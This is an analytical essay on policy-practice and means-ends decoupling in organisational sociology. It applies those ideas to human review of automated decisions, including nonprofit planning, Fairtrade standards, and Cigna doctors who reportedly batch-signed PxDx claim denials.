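# Policy-practice decoupling and means-ends decoupling in human review of automated decisions

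## Two ways a policy can fail, and what human review is for

In the sociology of organisations, decoupling is a lasting gap between what an organisation formally says and what it does or achieves. Sociologists developed the idea in the 1970s, thinking largely of schools, hospitals and government offices, and now distinguish two forms. Policy-practice decoupling, also called "symbolic adoption", occurs when an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out, or routinely breaks it. Means-ends decoupling, also called "symbolic implementation", occurs when an organisation carries out a policy but this does little or nothing to achieve the policy's goal.

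Banks, insurers, welfare offices and employers use automated systems to score applicants, refuse claims or flag suspected fraud, and many of them say that a person reviews the output. This safeguard has become common as organisations hand decisions to software, and it can fail in two ways. Perhaps no one really reviews the output, or someone reviews it conscientiously and the wrong decisions still go through. An outsider who sees only the wrong decisions cannot tell which failure occurred, but the two need different remedies. Closer supervision might correct a reviewer's neglect, but it would not help a reviewer who already reads every file and lacks the information to see what is wrong with it.

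A policy works by changing what people do, which in turn changes an outcome. In policy-practice decoupling, people don't follow the policy, and in means-ends decoupling, they follow it without producing the intended outcome. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) contains what can serve as an everyday example of each, though it doesn't use these labels. A building's owner puts up No Smoking signs because a building without them invites charges of negligence and, at the extreme, closure by the state. The signs protect the owner whether or not anyone enforces them. If people smoke there anyway, the policy has not become a practice. A bus company must serve its required routes whether or not many passengers ride them. If a bus runs empty, the company has followed the policy but carried nobody, and carrying people was presumably the point of requiring the route.

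A bad outcome alone does not show whether people failed to follow the policy or followed it and it did not work. If nobody enforced a smoking ban, smoke in the corridor is no evidence against smoking bans. Bad air would be evidence against them only if people had obeyed the ban. Both failures can also occur together, as when staff half-follow a rule that would not have worked even if they had followed it fully.

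### Why organisations adopt rules and then work around them

The standard view in 1977, which went back to Max Weber, was that organisations have departments, job titles and written procedures because formal structure is the best way to coordinate complicated work. Meyer and Rowan thought this view assumed that organisations follow their formal structure in practice. Earlier fieldwork had already cast doubt on that assumption by finding a wide gap between the formal organisation and the informal one. If formal structure often fails to govern the work, its usefulness in governing the work can hardly be the whole reason it exists.

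Meyer and Rowan's alternative explanation was legitimacy. Modern societies have ready-made ideas about what a proper organisation has, such as a personnel department, a safety programme, certified professionals and orderly accounts. Law, public opinion, schooling and the courts' notions of negligence all support these ideas. Meyer and Rowan called them rationalised myths. By "myth" they meant a rule that people accept as the proper means to some purpose without first finding out whether it works, not necessarily a false one. An organisation that builds such rules into its structure is harder to accuse of negligence and attracts money and support more easily than one that leaves them out, however well the second does its work.

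They observed that organisations bring in economists and commission econometric analyses that perhaps no one reads, understands or believes. The analyses still reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can use them to show that they followed prudent procedures. A reviewer's signature on an automated decision could serve the same purposes.

Organisations have difficulty following the rules they adopt because general rules fit particular cases badly, as when a mandated curriculum does not suit a school's pupils or the conventional treatment makes little sense for a patient. The rules also come from different sources and contradict one another. An organisation could refuse the rules, follow them rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, admit openly that its structure does not match its work, or promise reform. Meyer and Rowan thought all of these were at best partial solutions. By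 promising reform, for instance, an organisation concedes that its present structure is not legitimate. Organisations instead keep the rules officially in place and shield daily work from them.

The shielding mostly happens through ordinary management. Managers delegate work to professionals without monitoring them closely. They state goals vaguely or replace measurable goals with categories to tick, so that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". They avoid collecting data on results and make inspections ceremonial, while staff coordinate the actual work informally. Meyer and Rowan called the attitude behind this the logic of confidence. Everyone assumes that everyone else is doing the job in good faith, and close inspection would violate that assumption. Outside bodies such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees join in. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud, and they took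 no position on whether loosely run organisations serve society worse; people bound by good faith might even do better in the long run.

They expected the pattern mainly where output is hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car, and the law can condemn it. It is much harder to discredit a high-school graduate, so schools depend more on credentials than on results.

The article makes its argument in six propositions and presents no data of its own. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) describes two later field studies that support it. At a small American liberal arts college, Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger found written policies that mirrored affirmative action law, but an affirmative action officer who allowed considerable flexibility in actual hiring. This gave the college legitimacy while leaving the teaching departments their latitude. At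 Swedish Rail, Brunsson and Olsen followed a radical reorganisation that managers expected to end in near chaos, but the trains and the operational supervisors carried on almost undisturbed. The separation between the reform and daily operations even helped the managers, because the operating departments cooperated more willingly with changes that did not affect their work. These two cases show that policy-practice decoupling happens, but they provide little evidence of how often. They also leave open how long it can last, since Boxenbaum and Jonsson point out that an organisation can expect shame instead of the legitimacy it sought if outsiders discover the decoupling.

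### From missing practice to missing results

Meyer and Rowan described more than the gap between policy and practice, which is all that most later writers took from them. Summing up what researchers had seen in loosely coupled organisations, they mention broken rules, vague inspections and decisions that are "often unimplemented, or if implemented have uncertain consequences". Leaving a decision unimplemented is policy-practice decoupling, and implementing it without knowing what it achieves is means-ends decoupling. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) quote the passage in *Decoupling revisited* for this reason. The line about hospitals also suggests means-ends decoupling, since a hospital that treats its patients has a practice but has stopped asking what that practice achieves.

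Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, developed the neglected half of that sentence into the concept of means-ends decoupling. They argue that management science has spread, and with it the demand that organisations be accountable and transparent on a growing range of matters, from protecting nature to employee morale. Under that pressure, a policy that exists only on paper becomes hard to maintain. The logic of confidence depends on outsiders not inspecting, but an auditor asks for the training records, the minutes and the name of the responsible officer. So organisations that might once have filed a policy away now align their practices with it.

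Following a policy does not guarantee results, though. An auditor can establish fairly easily that a procedure took place. It is often much harder to tell whether the procedure does any good, and in many fields nobody knows. Monitoring can therefore close the gap between policy and practice without narrowing the gap between means and ends. Bromley and Powell argue that means-ends decoupling has become the more common and more consequential form, and that people have overlooked its rise because they tend to equate decoupling with broken promises.

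Some direct evidence supports the part of the argument about monitoring. In *Decoupling Under Scrutiny*, Brandtner (2021) compared what nonprofit organisations in a large American metropolitan area said about their management in a survey with what they said on their websites, about five million words of text. He used differences between the two as a measure of decoupling and tested whether accountability reduces it. He found that professionalism and evaluation prevent such inconsistency. Because the study compared only statements, it does not show whether the well-evaluated organisations achieved more.

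Bromley and colleagues attribute symbolic adoption to an organisation's unwillingness or inability to carry out the policy. They also cite research in which decoupling was more likely when an organisation had adopted a practice under coercion. They associate symbolic implementation with organisations that answer to several authorities at once and take on practices only loosely related to their main purpose. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (2022), a systematic review of sixty articles, links policy-practice decoupling with weak evaluation, monitoring and sanctions. It links means-ends decoupling with strong monitoring, serious effort and substantial resources in a field too opaque for anyone to trace how the effort affects the goal.

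Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, calls a field opaque when observers struggle to see what people in it do, connect policies causally to outcomes, and measure the results. Opacity makes both forms of decoupling harder to detect, because observers may not notice that people are neglecting a policy, or may mistake diligent but ineffective compliance for success. Wijen adds that strict rules against neglecting a policy can make compliance even less effective.

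Bromley and Powell name three consequences of monitoring and evaluating activities whose connection to their ends is unclear. First, internal structures grow more complex. The sociologist Michael Power, whom Bromley and colleagues quote, saw this in auditing, where organisations set up audit committees and appoint internal auditors and audit officers specifically to deal with the external audit. The audits take place, but the units that manage them are separate from the organisation's main work. Second, reform becomes perpetual. Presumably, an organisation has to respond to a disappointing result, and even if it cannot tell what caused the result, it can revise the procedure, after which the same thing happens again. Third, resources are diverted from core goals, because the people who document, report and revise are not doing the organisation's main work.

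The weakest part of this argument is the claim that means-ends decoupling now prevails. It rests on a reading of existing research and an argument about social trends, and no one has counted cases. Counting would be difficult because identifying an ineffective policy requires evaluating it, and in opaque fields that evaluation is missing. An unimplemented policy is easier to identify, since anyone who looks can see that it isn't being carried out. Whether or not means-ends decoupling prevails, proof that a procedure took place is not proof that it worked.

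### Whose ends?

The literature on means-ends decoupling uses "ends" in two senses. Bromley and colleagues mean the core goals of the organisation that adopts the policy. Their examples are recycling, employee diversity and charitable giving, which a company may carry out effectively without contributing much to its primary goals. The third consequence above, resources diverted from core goals, fits this sense. Wijen means the goals of the people who developed the policy, and he contrasts the letter of their rules with the spirit. He attributes this sense to Bromley and Powell as well. A firm whose recycling scheme keeps waste out of landfill, at some expense and with no benefit to sales, shows means-ends decoupling in the core-goals sense but not in Wijen's.

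Whether human review counts as a success can depend on which goal it is judged by. Take a lender that has a person review every automated refusal, under a law meant to protect applicants from mistakes. Suppose the reviewers reverse many wrong refusals, but the additional loans do not cover the cost of the review. The review is then a poor means to the lender's core goal of profit, but it does what the lawmakers wanted. If the reviewers instead confirm every refusal within seconds, and this satisfies the regulator, the review serves the lender without protecting applicants. People who ask whether human review works usually want to know whether it protects anyone. From here on, "ends" therefore has Wijen's sense of the goal that a policy's makers state for it.

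In *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, a reply to Wijen, Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) object that calling a missed goal a kind of decoupling confuses symbolic adoption with mere ineffectiveness. They argue that policy-practice decoupling concerns legitimacy, or how an organisation looks to those who judge it. They see a means that does not reach its end as a technical problem of design and performance, which other theories already cover. They may well be right about the theory. But the two problems have different remedies, so anyone trying to diagnose a failing safeguard has a reason to keep them apart, whatever they are called.

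Their other objection is stronger. They say that ends are "moving targets", which people often set or revise to suit the means they have. Several parties with conflicting interests may also be behind a single policy. This is a problem for human review, because a company whose reviewers catch no errors can always claim afterwards that the reviewers were there to reassure customers. The obvious precaution is to take the stated goal from what the people who introduced the policy wrote at the time, and to say whose goal it is where a legislature and a company want different things.

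Haack and Schoeneborn also point to research in which empty talk eventually changed behaviour. When managers publicly commit to a standard, critics hold them to it, and practice gradually moves closer to policy. That is a good reason to reserve the word decoupling for a gap that lasts, and not to apply it while staff are still learning a new rule.

### The purposes of human review

In this field, human review means that a person checks an automated output before or after it takes effect and has formal power to change it. An override is a reviewer's departure from that output. Much of the importance of human review comes from European data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement, when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it permits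 such decisions based on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. An organisation therefore has a motive to install a reviewer regardless of what the reviewer accomplishes, which is the situation Meyer and Rowan described.

Advocates of review claim three purposes for it, and the demands these make on the reviewer differ.

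The most familiar purpose of human review is to correct errors. For this the reviewer needs evidence beyond the output itself, enough time and competence to weigh it, and freedom to disagree. Even then, the reviewer is prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Psychologists who studied cockpit automation in the 1990s described two forms of it. An operator may miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or may act on a wrong recommendation even though other instruments contradict it. The tendency is understandable, because people who use a system that is usually right learn that checking seldom finds an error, and they rarely have to justify agreement in writing. But constant agreement does not by itself prove automation bias, since the outputs may have been correct, the employer may discourage overrides, or the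 reviewer may never have opened the file.

Overrides can also do damage. Imagine 1,000 automated decisions of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers examine every one. They correct 30 of the wrong decisions and, in good faith, change 45 of the 900 correct decisions into wrong ones. Seventy of the original errors remain, 45 new ones join them, and the total has risen from 100 to 115. In general, if *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they spoil, review reduces the number of errors only if

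*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

With one output in ten wrong and 30 per cent of those corrected, reviewers must spoil fewer than about 3.3 per cent of the correct outputs to do any net good. If the system improves until only one output in a hundred is wrong, the limit drops to about 0.3 per cent. A better system therefore leaves its reviewers less room for misjudgement, and a policy of reviewing everything, faithfully carried out, can defeat its own goal. (The count treats all errors as equally bad. Where a wrongful refusal hurts far more than a wrongful approval, the sum needs weights.)

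A second purpose of human review is to give the affected person a hearing. For this, the reviewer has to receive that person's account, understand it and be able to act on it. An internal check may correct many errors without giving anyone a hearing. Many people also value a hearing for reasons other than accuracy. They want someone to listen and give reasons, and they may want this even if the decision doesn't change.

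The third purpose is to make a particular person answerable for the decision, so that they can explain it and bear the consequences if it was indefensible. A signature partly achieves this, but less so if the signer could not practically have decided otherwise. In that case, someone who did not control the result takes the blame, while whoever chose the software or set the reviewer's workload avoids it.

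A review can serve one of these purposes and fail another. An appeals officer who listens patiently to every claimant but cannot see the data behind the score provides a hearing and corrects almost no errors. A physician who signs refusals without reading them is legally answerable for them, but has neither heard the patient nor looked for mistakes. The same practice may therefore show means-ends decoupling for error correction and none for answerability, so anyone assessing a review has to specify the purpose.

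Telling the two failures apart also requires attention to the policy's wording. Suppose a rule requires an officer to approve each refusal, and the officer approves several hundred a day without opening a file. The officer has complied with the rule, so if it was meant to reduce mistaken refusals, the failure is means-ends decoupling. If the rule had required the officer to consider the applicant's file before approving, the same conduct would break it, and the failure would be policy-practice decoupling.

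## Nonprofit plans, sustainability standards and an aid office's accounts

Bromley and colleagues studied charities and their strategic plans to find both forms of decoupling in real organisations. A strategic plan sets out an organisation's goals for the next few years and how it intends to reach them. Businesses have written such plans for decades. Charities took them up later, often because a foundation or government agency would not fund them without one.

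### Plans on the shelf and plans in use

The researchers used tax records to identify 7,106 operating charities in the ten counties around San Francisco Bay. They approached 264 at random and interviewed the leaders of 200, usually for one and a half to two and a half hours. About half of the 200 had annual budgets below $200,000. Ninety-three leaders said their organisation had a strategic plan or was writing its first. The researchers dropped thirteen of these interviews because the current director knew or would say too little about the plan, and coded the other eighty.

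The researchers began without fixed categories. They noted what directors said in their own words, then grouped the notes, wrote definitions and went through the transcripts again. If a director could not find the plan or called it a doorstop, the researchers concluded that it had not reached daily work. They counted 24 such cases as symbolic adoption. They counted 49 cases as symbolic implementation because planning had become a regular task that changed how people worked. An organisation could fall under both headings, so at least seven of the eighty fell under neither.

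The shelved plans had different histories. The head of a youth centre for minority teenagers thought the plan helpful "because it's what other people want" and updated it about once a year, mostly alone. The leader of an infertility support group had taken planning seriously, but after her organisation had made what it thought were decisions, it realised it could not afford to hire anyone to carry them out. By contrast, a youth group always had a three-year plan in force, and its director compared the work to painting the Golden Gate Bridge.

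When two of the researchers independently coded a random fifth of the sample, they agreed on enactment, meaning what had become of the plan, 74 per cent of the time. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two people sorting plans at random in roughly the proportions the study reports would agree on nearly half of them. The thirteen discarded interviews may also have skewed the count, since a director who can say little about the plan is likely to have shelved it. But even if all thirteen had done so, there would be 37 shelved plans and 49 in use. More plans were therefore probably in use than shelved, though the exact shares are less certain. The researchers had expected the reverse, because the older theory implied that most organisations would protect their daily work from the plan.

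To see which organisations did what, they compared eight traits.

| Trait | Plans on the shelf (24) | Plans in use (49) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted to meet a pressing need or a funder's demand | 88% | 90% |
| Adopted to revisit the mission | 33% | 24% |
| Adopted as a management tool | 4% | 22% |
| People beyond the director and board took part | 67% | 90% |
| Planned at regular intervals | 38% | 69% |
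| Director in post two years or less | 50% | 31% |
| Affected by the economic downturn | 79% | 69% |
| Older organisation | 46% | 47% |

Participation and regular planning distinguish the two groups better than outside pressure, which almost everyone felt. The researchers then used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for samples too small for regression, to look for combinations of traits that usually accompany an outcome. Organisations used their plans when the director saw planning as a management tool and the organisation was either older or hurt by the downturn. Plans went unused where few people took part and the director was new, and in older, financially stretched organisations that planned irregularly and involved few people.

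These combinations cover only a minority of cases. The two for plans in use account for 16 and 14 per cent of the 49 organisations that used their plans, or about eight and seven organisations. The researchers treat the absence of a managerial motive as a necessary condition for shelving a plan, since 23 of the 24 organisations that shelved theirs lacked one, but so did 38 of the 49 that used theirs. They warn that the method does not establish causes. Wide participation may lead an organisation to use its plan, as they suggest, or staff may be more willing to take part when the plan already matters.

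### Did the nonprofit study measure results?

The researchers classified plans by their effect on daily routines and did not check whether the charities with living plans fed more people or trained more students than the others. They called the 49 cases symbolic because the leaders could not know for certain whether planning helped them achieve their mission. By "symbolic" they meant that a plan sends a signal to an audience, and they said explicitly that such a plan need not be superficial or without consequence.

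The coding scheme therefore had no category for a plan that worked. The codes grouped under symbolic implementation included "plan achieved" and one for organisations that had considered closing because of what the plan showed. The director of a soup kitchen, for instance, used planning to ask whether the community still needed the kitchen. That use of planning was closely tied to the kitchen's mission, and a study of means-ends decoupling ought to be able to record it as a success.

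Bromley and colleagues conclude that as an organisation implements a symbolic structure more thoroughly, policy-practice decoupling decreases and means-ends decoupling increases. They illustrate this with an imaginary school that spends all its time and money on planning and has to close. Their data could not have contradicted this conclusion, because they had classed every plan in use as means-ends decoupling. The interviews can fairly be read as showing that most of these charities carried out their plans without knowing what the plans achieved. That is a real finding about opaque work, but it does not show that the plans achieved nothing.

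Whether a plan achieves its ends also depends on whose ends are meant. Many leaders saw a clear connection between having a plan and getting money. If a director wrote a plan to qualify for a grant, received the grant and then never used the plan, it served her purpose but not that of the funder, who presumably wanted a better-run charity.

The interviews have two further limits. The researchers spoke to few people below the top, so a plan that a director described as part of everyday life might have looked different to the staff. Each interview also covered the organisation at only one moment, although in eight cases the researchers could see it moving between the two forms. One was the youth centre with the lightly updated plan, which a few years earlier had spent a great deal of time on a large planning exercise because a public commission required one for a grant. Once the exercise was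 over, the centre made little use of the plan. An observer would have recorded symbolic implementation during the exercise and symbolic adoption afterwards.

### Wijen's trade-off

Wijen argues that strict enforcement can not only fail to produce results but also cause harm. He draws mainly on voluntary sustainability standards, the schemes behind labels such as Fairtrade, in which producers agree to social and environmental rules in return for the right to use the label.

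A shopper cannot tell from a bar of chocolate who harvested the cocoa or on what terms. Farms are remote, conditions differ between them, and poverty and soil damage have many interacting causes. A grower may break a standard because he does not know which of dozens of social and environmental issues matter, or because he copies a neighbour's bad practice. He may also cheat, because low wages and pesticides save money and nobody is checking.

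The people who run the standard respond by writing explicit rules that apply everywhere. They offer growers a higher price or access to selective buyers, audit them, and threaten to withdraw the label if they don't comply. They also teach approved methods. Uniform rules help with all of this. An inspector can check a farm against a list far more easily than against a phrase like "promoting social equity", and a grower with something to hide cannot claim that local conditions justify an exception. This part of the argument supports strict standards, because in an opaque field producers could use a looser standard to collect the benefits without doing the work.

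The second half of the argument relies on the same features. A rule aimed at one visible problem can make a connected problem worse, because the rule-maker looked at only part of the system. A method that suits one region may fail in another with different soil, incomes or customs. A farmer who knows a better local solution may not be allowed to use it, because the auditor checks for the approved one.

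Wijen's main example is Fairtrade's ban on child labour. The ban is clear, easy to justify to customers and relatively easy to inspect. But critics of Fairtrade whom he quotes reported that many small farmers saw a danger in enforcing it, because without the children's work a family's income could fall, and with it the children's chance of going to school. A Cameroonian farmer in the same report regarded the work as ordinary household chores. Wijen suggests that the ban may be feasible only for producers with middling incomes, who can afford to do without the help. Fairtrade's stated mission is to help disadvantaged producers combat poverty and take more control over their lives, so a rule that made poor families poorer would undermine that mission even if every farm complied.

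The same critics made a similar complaint about the requirement that small farmers join cooperatives. Fairtrade intended the cooperatives to strengthen the farmers' bargaining position, but the critics said the requirement worsened existing exploitation by traditional cocoa bosses.

Wijen concludes from this that remedying policy-practice decoupling may worsen means-ends decoupling, and vice versa. In a footnote he clarifies that the conflict is between the remedies, so an organisation with less of one form of decoupling need not have more of the other. Rigid rules secure compliance but may make the intended results harder to achieve, while flexible rules leave room for those results but make it easier to feign compliance. This claim is weaker than the relation Bromley and colleagues drew from the charities they studied, and more plausible. It also applies only in opaque fields. In a more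 transparent field such as athletics, Wijen notes, officials can test strictly for doping without damaging fair play.

The article is theoretical and offers little evidence for the trade-off. The farmers described a risk, but they had an interest in a looser rule, and Wijen gives no figures for school attendance before and after enforcement. He also reports that earlier studies of sustainability standards disagree, with some finding benefits and others finding little effect or even harm. Sorting these studies by how strict the standards were would have tested his argument directly, but he does not do this.

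One could also object that he has mistaken the ban's purpose. Some customers, and some of the people who wrote the rule, may believe no decent business should profit from child labour, whatever it does for family incomes. For them, keeping children out of certified fields is the goal itself, and a ban achieves it completely if farms obey it. The example shows means-ends decoupling only if one reads the ban as a means of reducing poverty. Fairtrade's published mission supports that reading but does not exclude the other.

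Wijen suggests three ways to soften the trade-off. The first is for rule-makers to use simulations or scenarios to think through a rule's side effects before imposing it. For a very poor region, he imagines a standard that limits working children's hours and tasks and requires employers to provide a minimum of schooling. This might well serve the children better, but it would run into the original difficulty because it would be much harder to audit. An inspector who finds a child in a field can enforce a ban on the spot but cannot tell how many hours the child has already worked that week.

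His second proposal is to get producers to share the standard's goals by selecting applicants carefully, training them and putting them in touch with one another, as some standards do through farmers' clubs. Producers who share these goals need fewer rules and can be trusted to improvise. Wijen admits that not everyone who joins purely for gain will come to share them. Smallholders also often adopt a standard only because their buyers insist on it, so a scheme that rejected everyone with that motive would exclude many of the people it exists to help.

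The third is to keep a few universal principles and add "niche" versions for particular settings. Small fisheries in developing countries, for example, cannot supply the data that the Marine Stewardship Council's standard requires of large cooperatives, and might need their own standard. The risk is that weak performers will present themselves as special cases. The most promising example is a coffee standard that Starbucks developed with Conservation International. They tested farming practices through field experiments in the growing countries before putting them into the rules, so they had some evidence about the link between means and ends.

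### Why an unhelpful policy survives

Dick (2015), in *From Rational Myth to Self-Fulfilling Prophecy?*, examined a UK police policy that allowed officers to work part-time, officially to keep the skills and experience of officers, most of them women. In the units where part-time officers worked, the arrangement seemed to bring few benefits, and people there saw it as interfering with operational goals. Managers nevertheless neither dropped the policy nor quietly stopped following it, and confidence in it survived.

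Dick explains this with the sociologist Robert Merton's distinction between a practice's manifest function, which is the purpose people acknowledge, and its latent functions, which are the other things it does. The manifest function was to retain officers. The latent function was to make managers more accountable for how they accommodated part-time work, which left them unwilling to refuse a request even when they disliked its effect on the rota.

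According to Dick, the official purpose of part-time working also helped to ease the efficiency gaps, through what she calls "institutional satisficing" (satisficing means settling for something good enough). Managers could invoke that purpose, too, to justify controversial ways of fitting part-time officers into frontline roles. As a result, part-time working sometimes served its intended purpose after all, more or less by luck.

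Dick treats this as sustained means-ends decoupling, and it fits Bromley and Powell's definition because the practice did little for the units' core work. It is less clear whether the policy failed to reach the goal its makers stated. A police force might keep experienced officers it would otherwise have lost, while the units that employ them struggle to cover their shifts. The policy would then be reaching its goal despite the burden on those units, and its survival would need no special explanation. In either case, the accountability mechanism shows that a policy can last without anyone being convinced that it works, as long as each manager would have to answer for refusing to apply it and none has to answer for its results.

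### The charity that counted toilets

*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) describes a charity where a measure meant for show came to dominate the work. The charity, called TDO in the paper, ran projects in Asia on energy, food, water and poverty. After donor countries became more anxious about how charities managed aid money, TDO's UK head office introduced "beneficiary statistics", a count of the people its projects reached.

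The Asia office took the beneficiary count seriously. It had been known for small pilot projects that looked for solutions suited to a particular place, but it now repeated existing projects to raise the number of beneficiaries. External consultants wrote in an evaluation that it did this simply to gain a few thousand more. Staff avoided advocacy, whose beneficiaries are hard to count and whose effects tend to appear after the reporting period has ended. In health work, the office built toilets and counted them. The number rose, but there was hardly any evidence that local people were healthier. The director for Asian operations told the researchers that this was "a success story" in the books but "a failure" for the office.

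The count governed the work even though both the UK director who had introduced it and several managers in the Asia office doubted it. The director told the researchers that the figures were only meant to give the organisation and its supporters some sense of the scale of its work. He knew that they could not measure what the projects were worth, and he was frustrated that some staff had come to feel "that's the most important thing". The managers in the Asia office could hardly believe that head office expected them to take such a poor measure seriously.

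The case fits the two categories awkwardly. Head office asked for a count and got one, so practice matched policy. The count also showed supporters a large number, as the director wanted, but it harmed the charity's mission. This is means-ends decoupling if the ends are the organisation's core goals, but judged by its stated purpose, the policy succeeded and had a harmful side effect.

The evidence consists largely of what a few senior people told the researchers. The director had a reason to disown a measure that had distorted his organisation's work, and he may not have thought about how the Asia office would react to it. A lack of evidence that health improved is also weaker than evidence that it did not. The change in the choice of projects is better supported, because the outside consultants saw it too.

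### When policymakers do not mean what they say

Ramoglou and colleagues think the director was playing what they call the institutional game. Decoupling theory usually assumes that the people who promote a policy want it carried out, and that only the people subject to it recognise it as a ritual. Ramoglou and colleagues find this lopsided, because if a charity's staff can recognise a metric as a ritual, so can the person who introduces it. That person may promote the metric because outsiders expect it, while silently expecting staff to adopt it for show and get on with their jobs. Their term for such demands is "symbolic pressures".

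Staff cannot tell from a director's words alone whether a pressure is symbolic. Suppose a director tells an office that it is imperative to do well on a certain metric. He may believe in the metric and want the office to work by it, or he may not care what the office does. He may also doubt the metric, and either want the office to work by it anyway or trust the staff to understand that they should leave their real work alone. Only the last of these is a symbolic pressure.

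Policymakers may avoid saying so openly because they have superiors and reputations to consider, and a director who told staff to ignore an official measure might look unserious or dishonest. People in the same profession often understand without being told. A newcomer hears senior colleagues praise a metric in public, sees them disregard it in private without consequences, and concludes that it can be ignored. Ramoglou and colleagues take from Wittgenstein the idea that words get their meaning from this kind of shared background. They believe TDO's director wrongly assumed that the Asia office shared his background. If it did not, ignoring the measure would have meant acting on a risky guess about what he wanted.

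They therefore advise policymakers to explain, where people may not share the background, that the organisation is adopting the measure for the sake of its standing, that the measure cannot do what its supporters claim, and that using it to guide work could do harm. They compare this to a doctor warning about a drug's side effects. They also advise managers to stop appraising staff narrowly by the numbers. This is probably the more useful suggestion, because staff whose promotion depends on a figure will chase it whatever they are told it means.

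The argument shows that some policymakers could behave like this, but not that many do. Ramoglou and colleagues at one point call symbolic pressures the default, but they also concede that whether policymakers are sceptical in this way is a factual question that theory cannot settle. One director's account of his own motives doesn't settle it either.

If Ramoglou and colleagues are right even some of the time, missing a stated goal may not count as failure, because leaders may have privately wanted something else. An executive might announce that a person will check every automated refusal to catch mistakes, but privately expect staff to sign without looking. Staff who do so break the announced policy but do what the executive wanted. If they examine every file instead, they follow the policy and cause what Ramoglou and colleagues would call an institutional accident.

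There are still good reasons to measure against the public statement. A law passed by several hundred legislators has no single private intention behind it. More importantly, a refused applicant can rely only on what the organisation said. If it promised a check it never intended to carry out, she has still gone without that check, and the executive's private view only explains why.

Ramoglou and colleagues also limit their argument to auditing and accounting practices that put numbers on an organisation's work. They exclude practices that express ethical commitments, such as respect for human rights. Their argument therefore covers a target for the number of files reviewed per week, but it seems not to cover a legal duty to have a person reconsider a refusal. An organisation may well have both the target and the duty.

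Their critique adds to a diagnosis the question of whether the people at the top meant their instruction. Its wording will not reveal this, but Ramoglou and colleagues allow that sanctions can. If an organisation ties pay or promotion to a rule beforehand, or disciplines someone afterwards for ignoring it, the pressure was real. If reviewers skip the check for years, their managers know, and nobody ever objects, it becomes hard to believe that the managers wanted the check.

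## Cigna's doctors and the claims denied in batches

American health insurers can refuse to pay for a test or treatment they consider not "medically necessary". In many states, a doctor employed by the insurer must first review the claim. In March 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at Cigna, which covered or administered plans for 18 million people, were signing such refusals in bulk without opening the patients' files. Lawsuits followed, largely over what it means for a policy to say that a doctor will decide.

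### How PxDx works

The system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses that justify each one. After a physician treats a patient and sends the bill, software checks the procedure and diagnosis codes against this list. Cigna pays automatically if they match and otherwise sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor it employs to judge claims.

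Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who became Cigna's chief medical officer, developed PxDx with his team after Cigna recruited him in 2010 to find savings. Ordinarily, a nurse screened a claim and a medical director reviewed it. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal this way could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying for a cheap test cost Cigna less than checking whether the patient had needed it. PxDx lowered the cost of refusing claims because the directors no longer had to open a file.

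Before PxDx, therefore, these claims had often received no review at all. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain test of the autonomic nervous system without looking at the patient's record. Its officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would mean refusing more than 17,800 claims a year, saving about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refused claim. Refusing the claims on medical grounds, unlike paying them unread, required a doctor. The officials expected "a negative customer experience" but added the test anyway.

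### What the doctor had to do

The doctor's duty came from several differently worded texts. Under Cigna's policies, as quoted in the plaintiffs' *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), determinations of medical necessity are made "by a Medical Director". California's Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed physician or other licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved" to deny a request on grounds of medical necessity. A California insurance regulation requires a "thorough, fair, and objective" investigation of each claim.

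None of these phrases expressly requires the doctor to open the patient's file. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect doctors to do so, and also to check the coverage policy and use medical expertise. Maryland law requires a company doctor to be objective and flexible, and the state's insurance administration wrote that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping the output" would find it difficult to comply.

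Former employees said the directors rubber-stamped the refusals, signing them electronically in batches without seeing patient records. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that fifty claims took about ten seconds. Most of these people spoke anonymously, but Muney, who gave his name, also said that no doctor or nurse reviews the PxDx cases. His account is more credible because he was defending the system. He thought that making doctors review each refusal by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require hiring many more of them.

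### What 1.2 seconds can prove

Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One director reportedly refused about 60,000 in one month and 121,000 in January and February combined. Two others refused more than 80,000 and more than 63,000, respectively, over two months. If all these counts cover the same period, three doctors signed most of the refusals.

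The counts come from internal spreadsheets. Cigna sent its directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared, and ProPublica saw a spreadsheet that listed directors by name with a number beside each in a column headed "PxDx". Former Cigna doctors said the numbers were total denials. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them. ProPublica attributes the average to company documents but doesn't explain how it was calculated. If someone divided the time logged in the system by the number of claims, for example, the result would leave out any reading a doctor did outside the system.

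If the average of 1.2 seconds per claim is right, doctors spent about a hundred hours in total on all 300,000 refusals. A doctor might have read a few files closely and clicked through the rest, but the average limits how many. If a real review takes at least *m* seconds and the average over all claims is *a* seconds, the share of claims that received a real review cannot be larger than *a*/*m*. At most 4 per cent of the claims can therefore have had thirty seconds of a doctor's attention, and at most 0.4 per cent can have had five minutes.

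If the director with 121,000 refusals had worked forty eight-hour days in those two months and done nothing else, she would have had about nine and a half seconds for each claim. Even someone who doubts the 1.2-second average can therefore conclude that she cannot have studied most of the files, provided the spreadsheet counts what the former doctors said it counts.

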